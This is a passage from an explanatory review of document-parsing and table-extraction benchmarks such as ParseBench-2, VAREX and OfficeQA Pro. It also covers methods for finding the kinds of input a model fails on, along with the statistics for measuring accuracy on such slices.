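The comparison favours the new metric because Doulcet and colleagues tuned it on the same scenarios. A high PCS therefore shows that the code follows the policy, but not that the policy is right or that the metric would handle new kinds of error equally well. The choice of pages also matters a great deal, since T-LAG scored 3 instead of 58.2 in a smaller test on five sample pages.

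ParseBench-2 also tested a language model as a judge, as Horn and Keuper had done, but with worse results. Claude Haiku 5.5 usually preferred a correct output to a faulty one, but when both outputs had errors, it chose the one with the more serious error 29% of the time. The two findings can both be true, because rating one table from 0 to 10 is a different task from choosing between two faulty ones, and ParseBench-2 used a single model and one judgment per comparison.

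### Uneven results across dimensions

ParseBench-2 has 4,317 pages and scores six dimensions separately. The overall score is their plain average. These are eight of the 44 configurations in the test, with "low" marking a low reasoning setting:

| System | Tables | Charts | Text | Forms | Formatting | Locating content | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | 94.6 | 92.6 | 90.3 | 81.8 | 93.6 | 87.5 | 90.1 |
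| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.1 | 74.1 | 92.7 | 77.8 | 89.4 | 86.2 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (low) | 92.8 | 68.2 | 89.7 | 77.2 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (low) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 81.0 | 75.1 | 87.9 | 62.5 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (low) | 89.4 | 33.9 | 86.7 | 75.9 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 75.6 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 80.6 | 64.0 | 76.6 | 71.1 | 79.0 | 82.2 | 75.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (low) | 92.2 | 46.7 | 87.4 | 79.0 | 88.4 | 51.9 | 74.3 |
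| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.4 | 12.1 | 89.2 | 75.4 | 87.4 | 73.0 | 70.1 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and MinerU2.5-Pro have the same overall score, but Gemini is 9 points better on tables and 30 points worse on charts. Some of MinerU's table pages failed for operational reasons and counted as zero.

A system can score very low on charts without misreading them if it describes them in words instead of extracting their data, as several systems do by default. One parser, Reducto r-1, went from 25.2 to 73.6 when the researchers turned on its optional chart feature. Describing charts in words may also be why GPT-6.1 Terra scores much worse than GPT-5.6 Terra on charts, even though it scores much better on tables.

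### Financial statements, insurance filings and dense tables

Half of the tables score comes from a core collection of 500 varied pages. Four collections of harder cases supply an eighth each:

| System | Core | Complex headers | Insurance filings | Financial tables | Dense tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.2 | 84.5 | 93.9 | 96.3 | 93.4 |
| LlamaParse (Agentic) | 94.9 | 75.2 | 85.3 | 92.2 | 86.5 |
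| Gemini 4 Argon (low) | 94.3 | 87.4 | 90.9 | 94.2 | 92.7 |
| Pulse (Ultra 2) | 90.7 | 65.7 | 85.3 | 92.4 | 71.5 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 86.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 | 90.0 | 76.1 |
| LightOnOCR-3 4B | 83.9 | 65.5 | 81.4 | 80.7 | 62.2 |
| Reducto (non-agentic) | 80.5 | 38.1 | 78.6 | 81.9 | 67.1 |

None of the seven systems did much worse on financial tables than on the core collection, and four did slightly better. Every system scored lower on insurance filings, but by less than ten points. Complex headers caused the largest drops, up to 42 points for Reducto's non-agentic mode. MinerU's score of 52.0 would have been higher without operational failures on some pages.

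The systems differ more on dense tables, where Claude Opus 5.5 loses 2.8 points and Pulse loses 19.2. Pulse's loss lowers its tables score by 2.4 points and its overall score by only 0.4.

Part of the loss on dense tables may come from the scoring. A parser that reads 99% of cells correctly at every table size would still score about 12 points lower on a table with 1,000 cells than on one with 50. Doulcet and colleagues don't report accuracy per cell by table size, so it isn't clear how much of Pulse's drop comes from reading cells less accurately. Claude's small loss suggests that it misreads very few cells even on dense pages.

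### The company's judgment and its own parser

The severity levels reflect the researchers' judgment of what would harm a reader, and some are debatable. The paper's introduction says that writing 1,250 as 1250 should not be penalized, but the policy treats the change as benign in forms and as a minor error in tables and text. The team also left 24 error types out of the grading because their severity depends too much on how the output is used. The team has not tested whether higher-scoring systems lead to fewer wrong answers in the applications that use their output.

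LlamaIndex also has a commercial interest in the ranking. Its product LlamaParse came first in both versions of the benchmark, with 84.9 in April and 90.1 in November. In November it led Claude Opus 5.5 by 4.4 points, about 3.1 of which came from charts. The vision models all received the same general transcription prompt, so a prompt written for charts might have reduced the gap. On tables, LlamaParse led by only half a point.

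The benchmark records detected errors separately from their penalties, so a buyer who thinks a missing value is as bad as a wrong one can change the penalties and recompute the scores without rerunning the parsers. But LlamaIndex still chose the pages, wrote the correct answers and decided which errors the software checks for.

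## Building test slices that reveal a cliff

A company that doesn't want to depend on someone else's choice of pages can build a test from its own documents. Suppose it suspects that its system misreads suppliers' statements once they have too many columns. It could check this in five steps:

1. Name the suspected axis in terms that software can measure. "Number of columns" will do, but "complicated tables" won't.
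2. Vary only that axis. Starting from real statements with 60 columns, software can delete columns to make versions with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 60, always leaving the column that holds the answer.
3. Ask the same question about every version, so that the right answer never changes.
4. Plot accuracy against width. If it drops between 16 and 32 columns, add versions with 20, 24 and 28 to see whether the drop is sudden.
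5. Compare the curve with accuracy on real statements of the same widths.

The second step is difficult because deleting columns also shortens the text and can move the answer closer to the start of its row. To control for length, the company can make another series of tables that gain rows as they lose columns, much as a comparison of row-major and column-major text used 256 cells in every table. To control for position, it can ask about an early, a middle and a late column at each width.

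The last step reveals causes that the edited versions leave out. If the model fails far more often on real 32-column statements than on edited ones, the cause may be something that usually accompanies width, such as smaller print.

Using the same tables in every version also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a system reads 270 of 300 tables correctly in one format and 240 of 300 in another. If the two sets contain different tables, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 2.9 points. If they contain the same n tables, only the tables with different results matter. Let b be the number that the system gets right only in the first format, and c the number it gets right only in the second. Then

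gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With b = 36 and c = 6, the gap is still 10 points, but its standard error falls to 2.1.

### The same forms in four representations

Barzelay, Azulai and colleagues (2026), in *VAREX*, used this paired design on 1,777 US government forms. They tested 20 models, 16 of them on all four of these representations:

- plain text in reading order
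- text with spaces added to keep the columns lined up
- an image of the page
- the lined-up text and the image together

To get reliable answers without copying them by hand, the researchers at IBM started with blank electronic forms. Software filled each box with a placeholder such as "TXT_001", and a language model inferred each box's purpose from the labels. The software then replaced the placeholders with invented names, dates and amounts. Because the software had written every value, only the field names could be wrong. After several rounds of checks, the researchers estimated that about 98.5% of the fields were correct.

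The scores are percentages of fields that exactly match the answer:

| Model | Plain text | Lined-up text | Gain from lining up (points) | Image | Lined-up text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.3 | 96.5 | +3.2 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 95.8 | +2.8 | 94.8 | 96.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.4 | 95.5 | +6.1 | 95.6 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 88.0 | 94.4 | +6.4 | 96.6 | 97.1 |
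| Ministral 14B | 85.0 | 92.9 | +7.9 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| InternVL3.5 2B | 75.8 | 88.9 | +13.1 | 85.6 | 89.4 |
| InternVL3.5 1B | 53.3 | 71.3 | +18.0 | 28.1 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 66.1 | 73.8 | +7.7 | 34.4 | 33.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (text only) | 91.8 | 95.9 | +4.1 | – | – |

Lining up the text helped every model, by about 3 points for the strongest and up to 18 for the smallest. Adding the image usually raised scores by only another point or two. Qwen 2.5 72B can't read images, but with lined-up text it scored higher than GPT-4o did with the image.

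Barzelay and colleagues write that any difference between representations must come from how the model processes them, since all four come from the same file. That isn't quite right for plain text. Suppose a form has boxes for a start date and an end date, and only the second is filled in:

```
Name       Start date     End date
Lee                       30 June
```

Suppose a table has columns for name, start date and end date, and one of the date cells in Lee's row is blank. In plain reading order, the table becomes "Name Start date End date Lee 30 June", and nobody could tell whether 30 June is the start date or the end date. Some of the accuracy lost with plain text may therefore be due to information that the conversion removed.

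The results also overstate how well text works compared with images, because the text came directly from digital files and contained no OCR errors. A company that works from scans would first need OCR to produce the lined-up text. VAREX also provides little evidence about wide or long tables, because its tables have a median of only three rows.

### Schema echo, a failure caused by the request

The two smallest models in the table seem to be very weak with images. Qwen3-VL 2B scored 73.8% with lined-up text and 34.4% with the image. It also seems unable to handle images of forms whose fields are in groups, such as an address with a street, a city and a postcode. It scored 93.3% on images of forms without groups and 26.8% on those with them.

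The cause was mostly in the request, not on the page. Each prompt included a *schema*, a JSON description of the fields to return. For forms with groups, the schema defined each group once, in a part labelled `$defs`, and referred to it elsewhere. Small models often returned something that looked like the schema instead of a filled-in form, which Barzelay and colleagues call *schema echo*. InternVL3.5 1B mostly copied the definitions, while Qwen3-VL 2B often found the right values but wrapped them in pieces of the schema, so they counted as wrong.

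When the schema contained `$defs`, the affected models produced output in the wrong form for 68–69% of documents, up from 2–3%, which lowered their scores by 45 to 65 points. To confirm the cause, the researchers replaced each reference in the schema with its definition and left the pages and fields unchanged. On the affected forms, Qwen3-VL 2B's score rose from 27.4% to 91.8% and InternVL3.5 1B's from 22.3% to 73.9%.

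Images made the echo more common. Qwen3-VL 2B returned the wrong form for 56% of documents when it received them as images and 17% when it received them as text, which explains most of its apparent weakness with images. A company that saw only the scores might have bought better scans or a larger model, when rewriting the schema would have solved most of the problem. The larger models in the test didn't produce the echo, and neither did NuExtract 2.0, a 2-billion-parameter model trained specifically for extraction. NuExtract scored 90.8%, while the model it was built from scored 9.7%.

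### Testing more than two points

VAREX also includes a test of image resolution. Barzelay and colleagues gave seven models the same forms at 200 dots per inch and again at 50:

| Model | 200 dots per inch | 50 dots per inch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 93.8% |
| InternVL3.5 2B | 85.6% | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.8% | 65.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 57.3% |
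| Qwen3-VL 8B | 96.6% | 56.9% |
| Ministral 14B | 94.8% | 55.1% |

InternVL3.5 2B is the weakest of the seven models on sharp images but beats four much larger ones on coarse images. A buyer who tested only sharp images would probably choose the wrong model for reading faxes.

Four of the models perform much worse at 50 dots per inch than at 200, but two points aren't enough to distinguish a cliff from a gradual decline. Testing at 150, 100, 75 and 60 as well would be enough, and a company could use the results to set the lowest scan quality it accepts.

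### Matched tables and unclear questions

In *VAREX*, models extract the contents of forms. *TABVERSE* applies the paired design to 700 questions about 629 tables from existing test sets. It writes each table in HTML, Markdown and LaTeX, then renders each version as an image. The images allow a comparison between text and image input, in addition to the comparison of HTML and Markdown discussed earlier.

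Whether HTML or a picture of the table works better depends on the model. Gemma 3 27B answered 53.4% of the questions correctly from HTML and 46.1% from a picture, while the small model SmolVLM2 answered 21.6% from HTML and 29.7% from a picture. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 65% either way. Half the questions are ones that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had mostly failed in a trial with pictures, so these scores don't estimate ordinary accuracy.

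In some of the structural tasks, the wording of the question mattered more than the format. In one task, the model had to return a table's first cell, and the full prompt included instructions to leave out the header row and count from zero. Removing those instructions lowered accuracy by 94.8 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 83.8 for GPT-5.2, apparently because the models treated the header as the first row. In another task, the model had to give the position of a value, and GPT-5.2 scored 52.7 points higher without the instructions.

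A score near zero is often a sign of such a misunderstanding. Gemini 3 Flash counted the columns correctly in at least 94.9% of the pictures, but the rows in at most 6.5%. A model that counted badly would be right more often than that by luck. Gemini seems instead to have counted the header as a row each time, which put it off by one. Before blaming a format, a tester should read a few dozen wrong answers and check whether they would be right under another reasonable reading of the question.

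### Long reports with invented contents

*SynthDocBench* (Verma, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) moved from single pages to whole reports. Its software generated 200 reports, averaging 51 pages and 17 charts each, along with 1,788 questions. Because the software drew the charts from stored data, the correct values were known in advance. It varied layout, length, type of evidence and type of question independently. For example, it picked the layout at random for 40% of the reports so that models couldn't link a layout to a topic.

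Here is how often four of the eight models read charts correctly in each third of a report:

| Model | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-VL-122B | 82.0% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 71.7% | 78.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.9% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8% | 34.2% | 30.1% |

The middle third was the hardest for five of the eight models. Each third has only about 180 to 240 questions, so chance could explain Gemini's 7-point dip, but not the 18.5-point drop for Qwen3.5-VL-122B. The thirds also contain different charts, so to show that position causes the drop, a tester would have to move the same chart from page 5 to page 25 and ask the same question. The paper's abstract also reports a sharp decline with document length, but the main results contain no curve of accuracy against length.

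Two settings unrelated to the reports' contents also changed the scores. Verma and colleagues joined several pages into one tall image before sending them to the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 36.9% of the questions with one page per image and 79.2% with ten, while GPT-4o stayed between 35% and 40%. The researchers conclude that Gemini needs to see several pages together, but the change also cut the number of images from about 51 to about 5, which might matter just as much.

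The other setting was resolution. Gemini's accuracy rose from 68.6% at 72 dots per inch (dpi) to 72.5% at 144, then fell to 68.3% at 216. The 216-dpi images exceeded a 4-megabyte limit, so the software compressed them more. The test therefore changed both resolution and compression, although only resolution was labeled.

To check the benchmark against the real PDFs in MMLongBench-Doc, the researchers compared how the two rank models. The rank correlation was 0.657, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Only six of the models have scores on both, and two unrelated rankings of six would agree at least this well about 9% of the time. This is weak support for the benchmark, and it concerns the order of the models rather than where each one fails. A company should compare individual slices, checking whether the reports that its synthetic test marks as hard are also the ones its system gets wrong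 in practice.

### Searching for weak slices without a suspect

Paired tests only work if someone already suspects that a format causes failures. *Slice discovery* is a way to search for groups of failures that nobody has identified yet. Domino, a 2022 method and the source of the earlier definition of a weak slice, does this in three steps.

First, a neural network turns each input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. Domino uses a network trained on pairs of images and captions, so images and phrases share an embedding space.

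The second step groups the inputs with a *mixture model*, which assumes that each input came from one of several hidden slices. It looks for the slices that make the data most probable, by maximising

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(embeddingᵢ | slice j) × [P(labelᵢ | slice j) × P(predictionᵢ | slice j)]^γ

Each input has an embedding, a correct label and the label that the tested model predicted. Using all three to group inputs favours groups that share a type of mistake, such as photos of empty sky that the model labels as birds. An ordinary grouping method would use only the embeddings, and might put all photos of birds together. A larger γ gives more weight to the mistakes relative to the inputs' similarity.

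In the third step, Domino averages the embeddings in each group and subtracts the average for the group's most common label. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches what remains.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with known weak slices in photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It found 36% of them, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. For photos, the phrase Domino ranked first correctly named the slice in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice. When a model had learned to rely on something that was only correlated with the right answer, a much simpler method that grouped inputs by correct and predicted label did better than Domino.

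Domino missed nearly two thirds of the weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like this can give a false sense of security. Weaknesses may be even harder to find in documents, because a statement with 20 columns looks much like one with 40, and an embedding trained on photo captions may barely distinguish them.

### What people conclude from the slices

A list of similar failures is only useful if someone can work out what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students. The students looked at groups of 20 photos in which a model had often missed an object, such as a train or a giraffe, and described where they thought the model was weak. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors.

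The researchers then collected photos that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than usual:

| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was clearly better than random errors. Surprisingly, descriptions were no more likely to be correct when the group was easy to describe. Among the slices from the two tools, 61% of all descriptions were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos.

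These tools look for errors, so they show the failures in a group and omit the successes. Suppose a tool shows 20 misread invoices, all with coloured headers. If the company has 1,000 invoices with coloured headers and the system reads 970 of them correctly, colour isn't the problem. The 20 invoices can't show this because the tool left out the 970 that were read correctly.

People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students looked at each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the slices from the two tools. A company could have several people write down their guesses separately and then test each guess.

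### Giving the search more guidance

Later methods rely more on people or on the model's internal activity. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes SemSlicer, in which a person names a possible slice, such as "reviews about location", and a language model decides whether each text belongs to it. Sorting 6,000 texts this way cost between $0.26 and $9.56 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

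On four test sets with 26 known slices, SemSlicer's labels correctly identified all seven slices on which a classifier did significantly worse, and wrongly flagged one other. But the labels were often poor for small slices. The best setup had an average F1 score of 75.9% overall and 59.2% on the test set whose slices each made up less than 3% of the texts.

When a slice is small, mislabelling even a small share of the other texts as members can leave the real members outnumbered. Suppose a slice makes up 2% of a test set, and accuracy is 40% on the slice and 97% on everything else. If the labelling model finds 90% of the slice but also wrongly selects 5% of the other texts, only 27% of the texts it selects belong to the slice. Average accuracy on the selected texts is about 82%, so a 57-point gap looks like one of about 15 points.

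Grouping test examples by format often doesn't require a language model. A short program can count columns exactly in a digital table, or in the correct transcription of a scanned one. SemSlicer is more useful for properties that are hard to code, such as "headers that use unusual abbreviations".

*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a few errors a person has already grouped. The person then labels more examples, chosen because the method's predictions for them are the least certain. With 250 of 12,504 possible labels, the method recognised one kind of online comment with 85.8% accuracy.

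An accuracy of 85.8% means little for a rare slice. If 2% of documents belong to the slice, a method that always answers "no" is 98% accurate. The 85.8% is also the highest test score reached at any point in training, so a new test would probably give a lower one. The method learned to recognise comments about women or Christians from a few hundred labels, but its simpler version hardly improved at recognising comments that readers had marked as sad, even with close to 1,000 labels. Zhang and colleagues tested only comments, with one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

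### Using a model's internal concepts

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, look inside the model for slices. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate concepts, each with a short description that another model wrote. Let s(c, i) be how strongly concept c is active on question i, and let m(i) be the model's score on that question. The model's score for the concept is

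score(c) = Σᵢ m(i) × s(c, i) / Σᵢ s(c, i)

If a concept has a strength of 0.9 on a question that the model gets wrong and 0.1 on one that it gets right, its score is 0.1.

Across ten benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B scored poorly on concepts related to time periods, checking for palindromes and politely refusing requests. Unlike the other tools, the method also shows what a benchmark leaves out. The ten benchmarks never activated 314 of the model's concepts. When the researchers dropped a random fifth of the questions and repeated the analysis 100 times, the concept scores barely changed.

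Stable scores can still mislead. A concept might score low only because it tends to appear in hard questions, and Bohacek and colleagues don't correct for this. The method also can't detect concepts the model lacks, which is a worse limitation for rare formats. If a model has seen so few nested headers that it has no internal concept for them, they won't appear on the list, however often the model misreads them.

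A company switching models may be more interested in where the two differ. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) combines an embedding of each word with the probabilities that two models give it, then uses a sparse autoencoder to find the kinds of text that one model predicts better. It found differences in how models handle formatting even when their overall prediction scores were almost identical. But it keeps only features with a large difference between the models, so it would miss a failure on wide tables that both models share equally.

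### How many examples a slice needs

However a company finds a slice, it needs enough examples to measure accuracy on that slice. If a slice makes up 2% of documents, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 examples of it. If the system gets 12 of those 20 right, its measured accuracy is 60%, but its true accuracy on the slice could be much higher or lower.

The *Wilson interval* gives a plausible range. For a measured accuracy p on n examples, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are

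[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here are some results:

| Correct answers | Measured accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 180 of 300 | 60% | 54% to 65% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |

With 20 examples, the company can tell that the system scores below its 97% on ordinary documents, but not whether it fails on a quarter of the slice or more than half.

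For the last row, the simpler textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would run from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that 20 correct answers prove the system never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that intervals of this kind fail on small test sets and recommends Wilson or Bayesian ones. In simulations for *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), 95% Wilson intervals usually contained the true value between 92.5% and 97.5% of the time. At worst, with 11 examples and a true accuracy of 95%, they contained it 89% of the time.

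All these intervals assume that the examples are independent, and documents from the same supplier usually aren't. If a system misreads one of a supplier's statements, it will probably misread the next one too. With m documents per supplier and a correlation r between their results, n documents carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. For 300 statements from 30 suppliers, with ten each and a correlation of 0.5, that is only about 55. The interval around 60% then widens to about 47% to 72%. Adding suppliers therefore helps more than adding statements from the same ones.

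### Oversampling and reweighting

If wide tables make up 2% of documents, the company would need a random sample of about 15,000 documents with known correct answers to get 300 wide tables. It can instead choose 300 wide tables and 700 ordinary documents. Suppose the system gets 180 of the wide tables and 679 of the ordinary documents right.

The plain average is now 85.9%, which is far too low because the test contains 15 times as many wide tables as the company's real mix. To correct this, the company weights each group by its real share:

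0.98 × 97% + 0.02 × 60% = 96.3%

This is the same as counting each wide table about one twenty-first as much as each ordinary document. The corrected average has a standard error of 0.63 points, compared with 0.60 for a random sample of 1,000. So with the same amount of labelling, the slice's interval narrows from 39 points to 11, and the overall score is only slightly less precise.

To get the weights, the company only has to count how many of its recent documents have wide tables. It doesn't need correct answers for those documents. If a new supplier raises the share from 2% to 10%, the company can put in the new weights and get 93.3% without running the test again.

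This works only if the 300 wide tables are a random sample of all the wide tables. If the company takes them from customer complaints, it will have mostly failures, and no weighting can correct for that. Benchmarks whose tables were chosen because parsers had failed on them have the same problem.

### Why a discovered slice needs fresh data

A search through many slices will turn up some that look weak even when none are. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time on every kind of document, and a tool checks 200 slices of 20 documents each. Each slice has about a 1.1% chance of scoring 70% or less by bad luck. On average, about two of the 200 will score that low, and if the slices don't overlap, the chance that at least one will is about 90%.

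The tool will report exactly those slices, and someone will probably find an explanation for them. Retesting them on the same documents gives the same low scores, but on new documents their accuracy would return to about 90%.

The company should therefore write down the definition of the slice before it looks at any new results. The definition should be specific enough for someone else to apply, such as "statements with a coloured header and more than 25 columns". The company should then collect new documents that fit the definition, whether or not the system reads them correctly, and calculate the interval from those alone. The simplest way to get these documents is to set aside half of the test set before the search begins.

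Anyone building a test slice should also check the answer key. On 91 of the forms in VAREX, none of the 18 models that could read images got every field right. Barzelay and colleagues looked at a sample of these forms and found that most of the best models' errors came from mistakes in the expected answers. A search for documents that every model fails will tend to find mislabelled ones first, and new documents labelled in the same way could repeat the mistakes.

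If the system still does poorly on fresh documents in the slice, the company knows where it fails but not why. The company can then go back to the paired design and remove only the colour from the same statements, then only the extra columns.

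## From file to answer: parsing and serialisation in OfficeQA Pro

A company that has found a slice of inputs its system handles badly still has to find out which step causes the errors. The system parses the file, serialises its contents and usually retrieves the parts that seem relevant to a question before the model answers. Each step works only with what the previous one passed on, so information lost early can affect the answer without anyone noticing.

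Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues (2026) built *OfficeQA Pro*, a benchmark in which answering a question involves all of these steps. They work at Databricks, which sells one of the parsers tested. The documents are US Treasury Bulletins, reports of 100 to 200 pages published monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that. Together they contain 89,000 pages and over 26 million numbers. Those from before 1996 are scans of paper, and many of the tables in the collection have several levels of headers.

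The benchmark has 133 questions, almost all with numerical answers, and only an exact answer counts. One question is how much US spending on national defence differed between 1940 and 1953. The agent has to add up the 12 monthly figures for each year and correct the totals for inflation, using two bulletins and a price index from the web. Of the questions, 62% need more than basic arithmetic, such as a linear regression, and 3% need a chart or other figure.

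The researchers chose deliberately hard questions. They started with 246 that models could not answer from memory, then dropped the 113 that two agents had both answered correctly, so scores on ordinary questions about the same bulletins would be higher.

### The file and the page

The defence question can go wrong before parsing begins, because the Treasury often revises its figures. The December 2013 bulletin, for example, changed three monthly values from the September issue. An outdated figure is still legible, so later steps won't catch the error unless they check a newer issue. The prompt told the agents to use the latest revision, but they often stopped at the first plausible number. Attempts to make them check for revisions often led to repeated searches, during which they lost track of results they had already confirmed.

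The next loss can occur when the page is read. A digital PDF usually has a *text layer*, which stores the printed characters, so software that uses it won't confuse a 6 with an 8. A scan is an image, sometimes with a text layer that OCR software added later. If a digit is lost because it is blurred or because the model has too few vision tokens for the page, a later step can sometimes recover it from a printed total.

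Opsahl-Ong and colleagues removed the text layers from all the PDFs, so the agents had to work from images even for recent bulletins. A company whose suppliers send digital PDFs can keep that layer and should see fewer misread digits, but they are still a problem with scans. When GPT-5.4 received the right pages as images, it did about 15% worse on questions about the 1930s to 1970s than on later ones, while the gap was about 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

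### The parser

In one of the study's examples, Databricks' parser converted a table of monthly government spending from 1940 to 1943 and got two cells wrong, July 1941 and May 1942. The errors would not affect a question about 1940, but a total for 1941 could be wrong, and nothing in the parsed table marks either cell as wrong. The defence question needs 24 monthly figures, and one wrong figure would make the answer wrong.

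To measure the effect of parsing, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues gave three agents either the raw PDFs or text from Databricks' parser. They also ran each version twice, once with the whole collection and once with only the pages that each question needed:

| Agent | All bulletins, raw | All bulletins, parsed | Right pages, raw | Right pages, parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
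| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 46.6% |
| Average | 34.1% | 46.6% | 51.6% | 59.7% |

Parsed text raised average accuracy by 12.5 points when the agents had to search all the bulletins and by 8 points when they already had the right pages. The gain was probably larger in the first case because agents can search for a phrase only in text, so a bad conversion can keep them from finding the right page as well as garble its figures. The agents also took 3 to 5 minutes per question with parsed text, compared with 13 to 31 minutes without it.

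The average relative gain of 16.1% in the paper's abstract matches the runs where models received the right pages. The same calculation gives about 44% for the runs with the whole collection. In those runs, GPT-5.4 answered 27 more questions correctly with parsed text, which is far too many to be luck. Opus gained only eight, which could be luck.

With raw PDFs, the agents relied on tools to extract the text. GPT-5.4 mostly ran Tesseract, a free OCR program, page by page. Much of the gain therefore comes from replacing one parser with a better one. A separate test comes closer to comparing a parser with a model's own reading of page images. Each model received the right pages in a single call, as images or as parsed text, and could search the web but not run code. Using parsed text instead of images raised GPT-5.4's score from 57.1% to 65.4%, Opus's from 36.1% to 57.1% and Gemini's from 52.6%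 to 56.4%.

On clean invoices, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 11 points lower when the parser Docling converted the pages first. Whether a parser helps depends on the parser and on how hard the pages are to read directly. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also compared three parsers using one agent design and the same three models. Average accuracy was 50.4% with Databricks' parser, 38.4% with Docling and 31.1% with the commercial parser unstructured.io.

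Databricks has a stake in that ranking, but the way easy questions were removed probably worked against its product. The two agents that decided which questions were too easy both used Databricks' parser, so the benchmark leaves out many questions on which that parser had worked well. The researchers also report that the parser still shifts or drops rows and columns and loses subheadings and footnotes.

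### Writing out nested headers

Nested headers make the next step, serialisation, harder. A bulletin table of the money outstanding on 30 September 1990 has one group of columns for currency and another for coins, and each group has a column headed "Total". Plain Markdown allows only one header row. If the software keeps only the lowest level of headers, the model receives two columns named "Total", one showing $297.5 billion and the other $19.6 billion. It could detect the duplicate, but matching each total to its group would require a guess or a return to the original page.

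Opsahl-Ong and colleagues avoided this by joining the levels into one long header, a format they call *hierarchical Markdown*:

```
Row | Sept. 30, 1990 > Currency > Total | Sept. 30, 1990 > Coin > Total
Amounts outstanding | $297,502,055,199 | $19,632,313,898
```

HTML can keep the levels separate. The researchers ran the same agent with 11 models on both HTML and hierarchical Markdown. HTML was better for seven models, Markdown was better for three, and neither was better for one. They conclude that HTML is slightly better overall.

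HTML scored higher than Markdown with seven of the 11 models, but its advantage is doubtful because the differences were small. Those seven models gave a total of 15 more correct answers with HTML, while the three that did better with Markdown gave 21 more. Claude Opus 4.5 accounted for 12 of those 21, scoring 55.6% with Markdown and 46.6% with HTML. The average over all 11 models was 43.5% for Markdown and 43.1% for HTML. Earlier studies found larger advantages for HTML on questions about table structure, but they used ordinary Markdown, which loses the upper headers. When those headers are kept, the choice of markup seems to matter little for these agents.

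### Retrieval

The agents normally searched the parsed files for words, much as a person would with a search box. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also tried *vector search*, which cuts the documents into pieces and finds those whose embeddings are closest to that of the query. Their pieces were 1,024 tokens long, so many began in the middle of a table and contained figures without column headers. These are the average scores for GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

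| Search method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word search in files | 50.4% |
| Vector search | 37.1% |
| Vector search with titles and dates added to each piece | 44.3% |
| Word search and vector search with titles and dates | 50.1% |

Adding the bulletin's date, the page header and any table titles recovered about half of the loss. These labels identify a table's subject but not what each column contains, which may be why word search still did better.

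A model can see that a piece of a table has no headers and look for the rest. That takes effort, and GPT-5.4 made about 220 tool calls per question with plain vector search, twice as many as with word search. It is harder to notice that a complete table reports the wrong quantity. Human annotators also missed this, for example when they took the total for "Public Debt Securities" for a question about interest-bearing public debt.

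Three annotators were given the right pages for 30 questions from the full set of 246. They got 51.1% right, while the three agents averaged 71.1% on raw PDFs. The annotators could read the pages without trouble, but they reported answers in the wrong units and made typing mistakes. Part of the benchmark's difficulty therefore does not come from parsing.

### The model and its answer

Even with the right pages and parsed text, the agents failed a third to a half of the questions. Most of these errors came from rounding too early or using the wrong formula, such as sample variance instead of population variance. Some came from taking a value from the wrong row or column.

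In the defence question, a program could easily check that the agent had used 24 monthly figures and given the answer in the right unit. Running the agent several times and keeping the most common answer raised accuracy modestly in this study. But if every run uses the same parsed file, any digit the parser misread will be wrong in every run, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that the parser was right.

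### Newer scores

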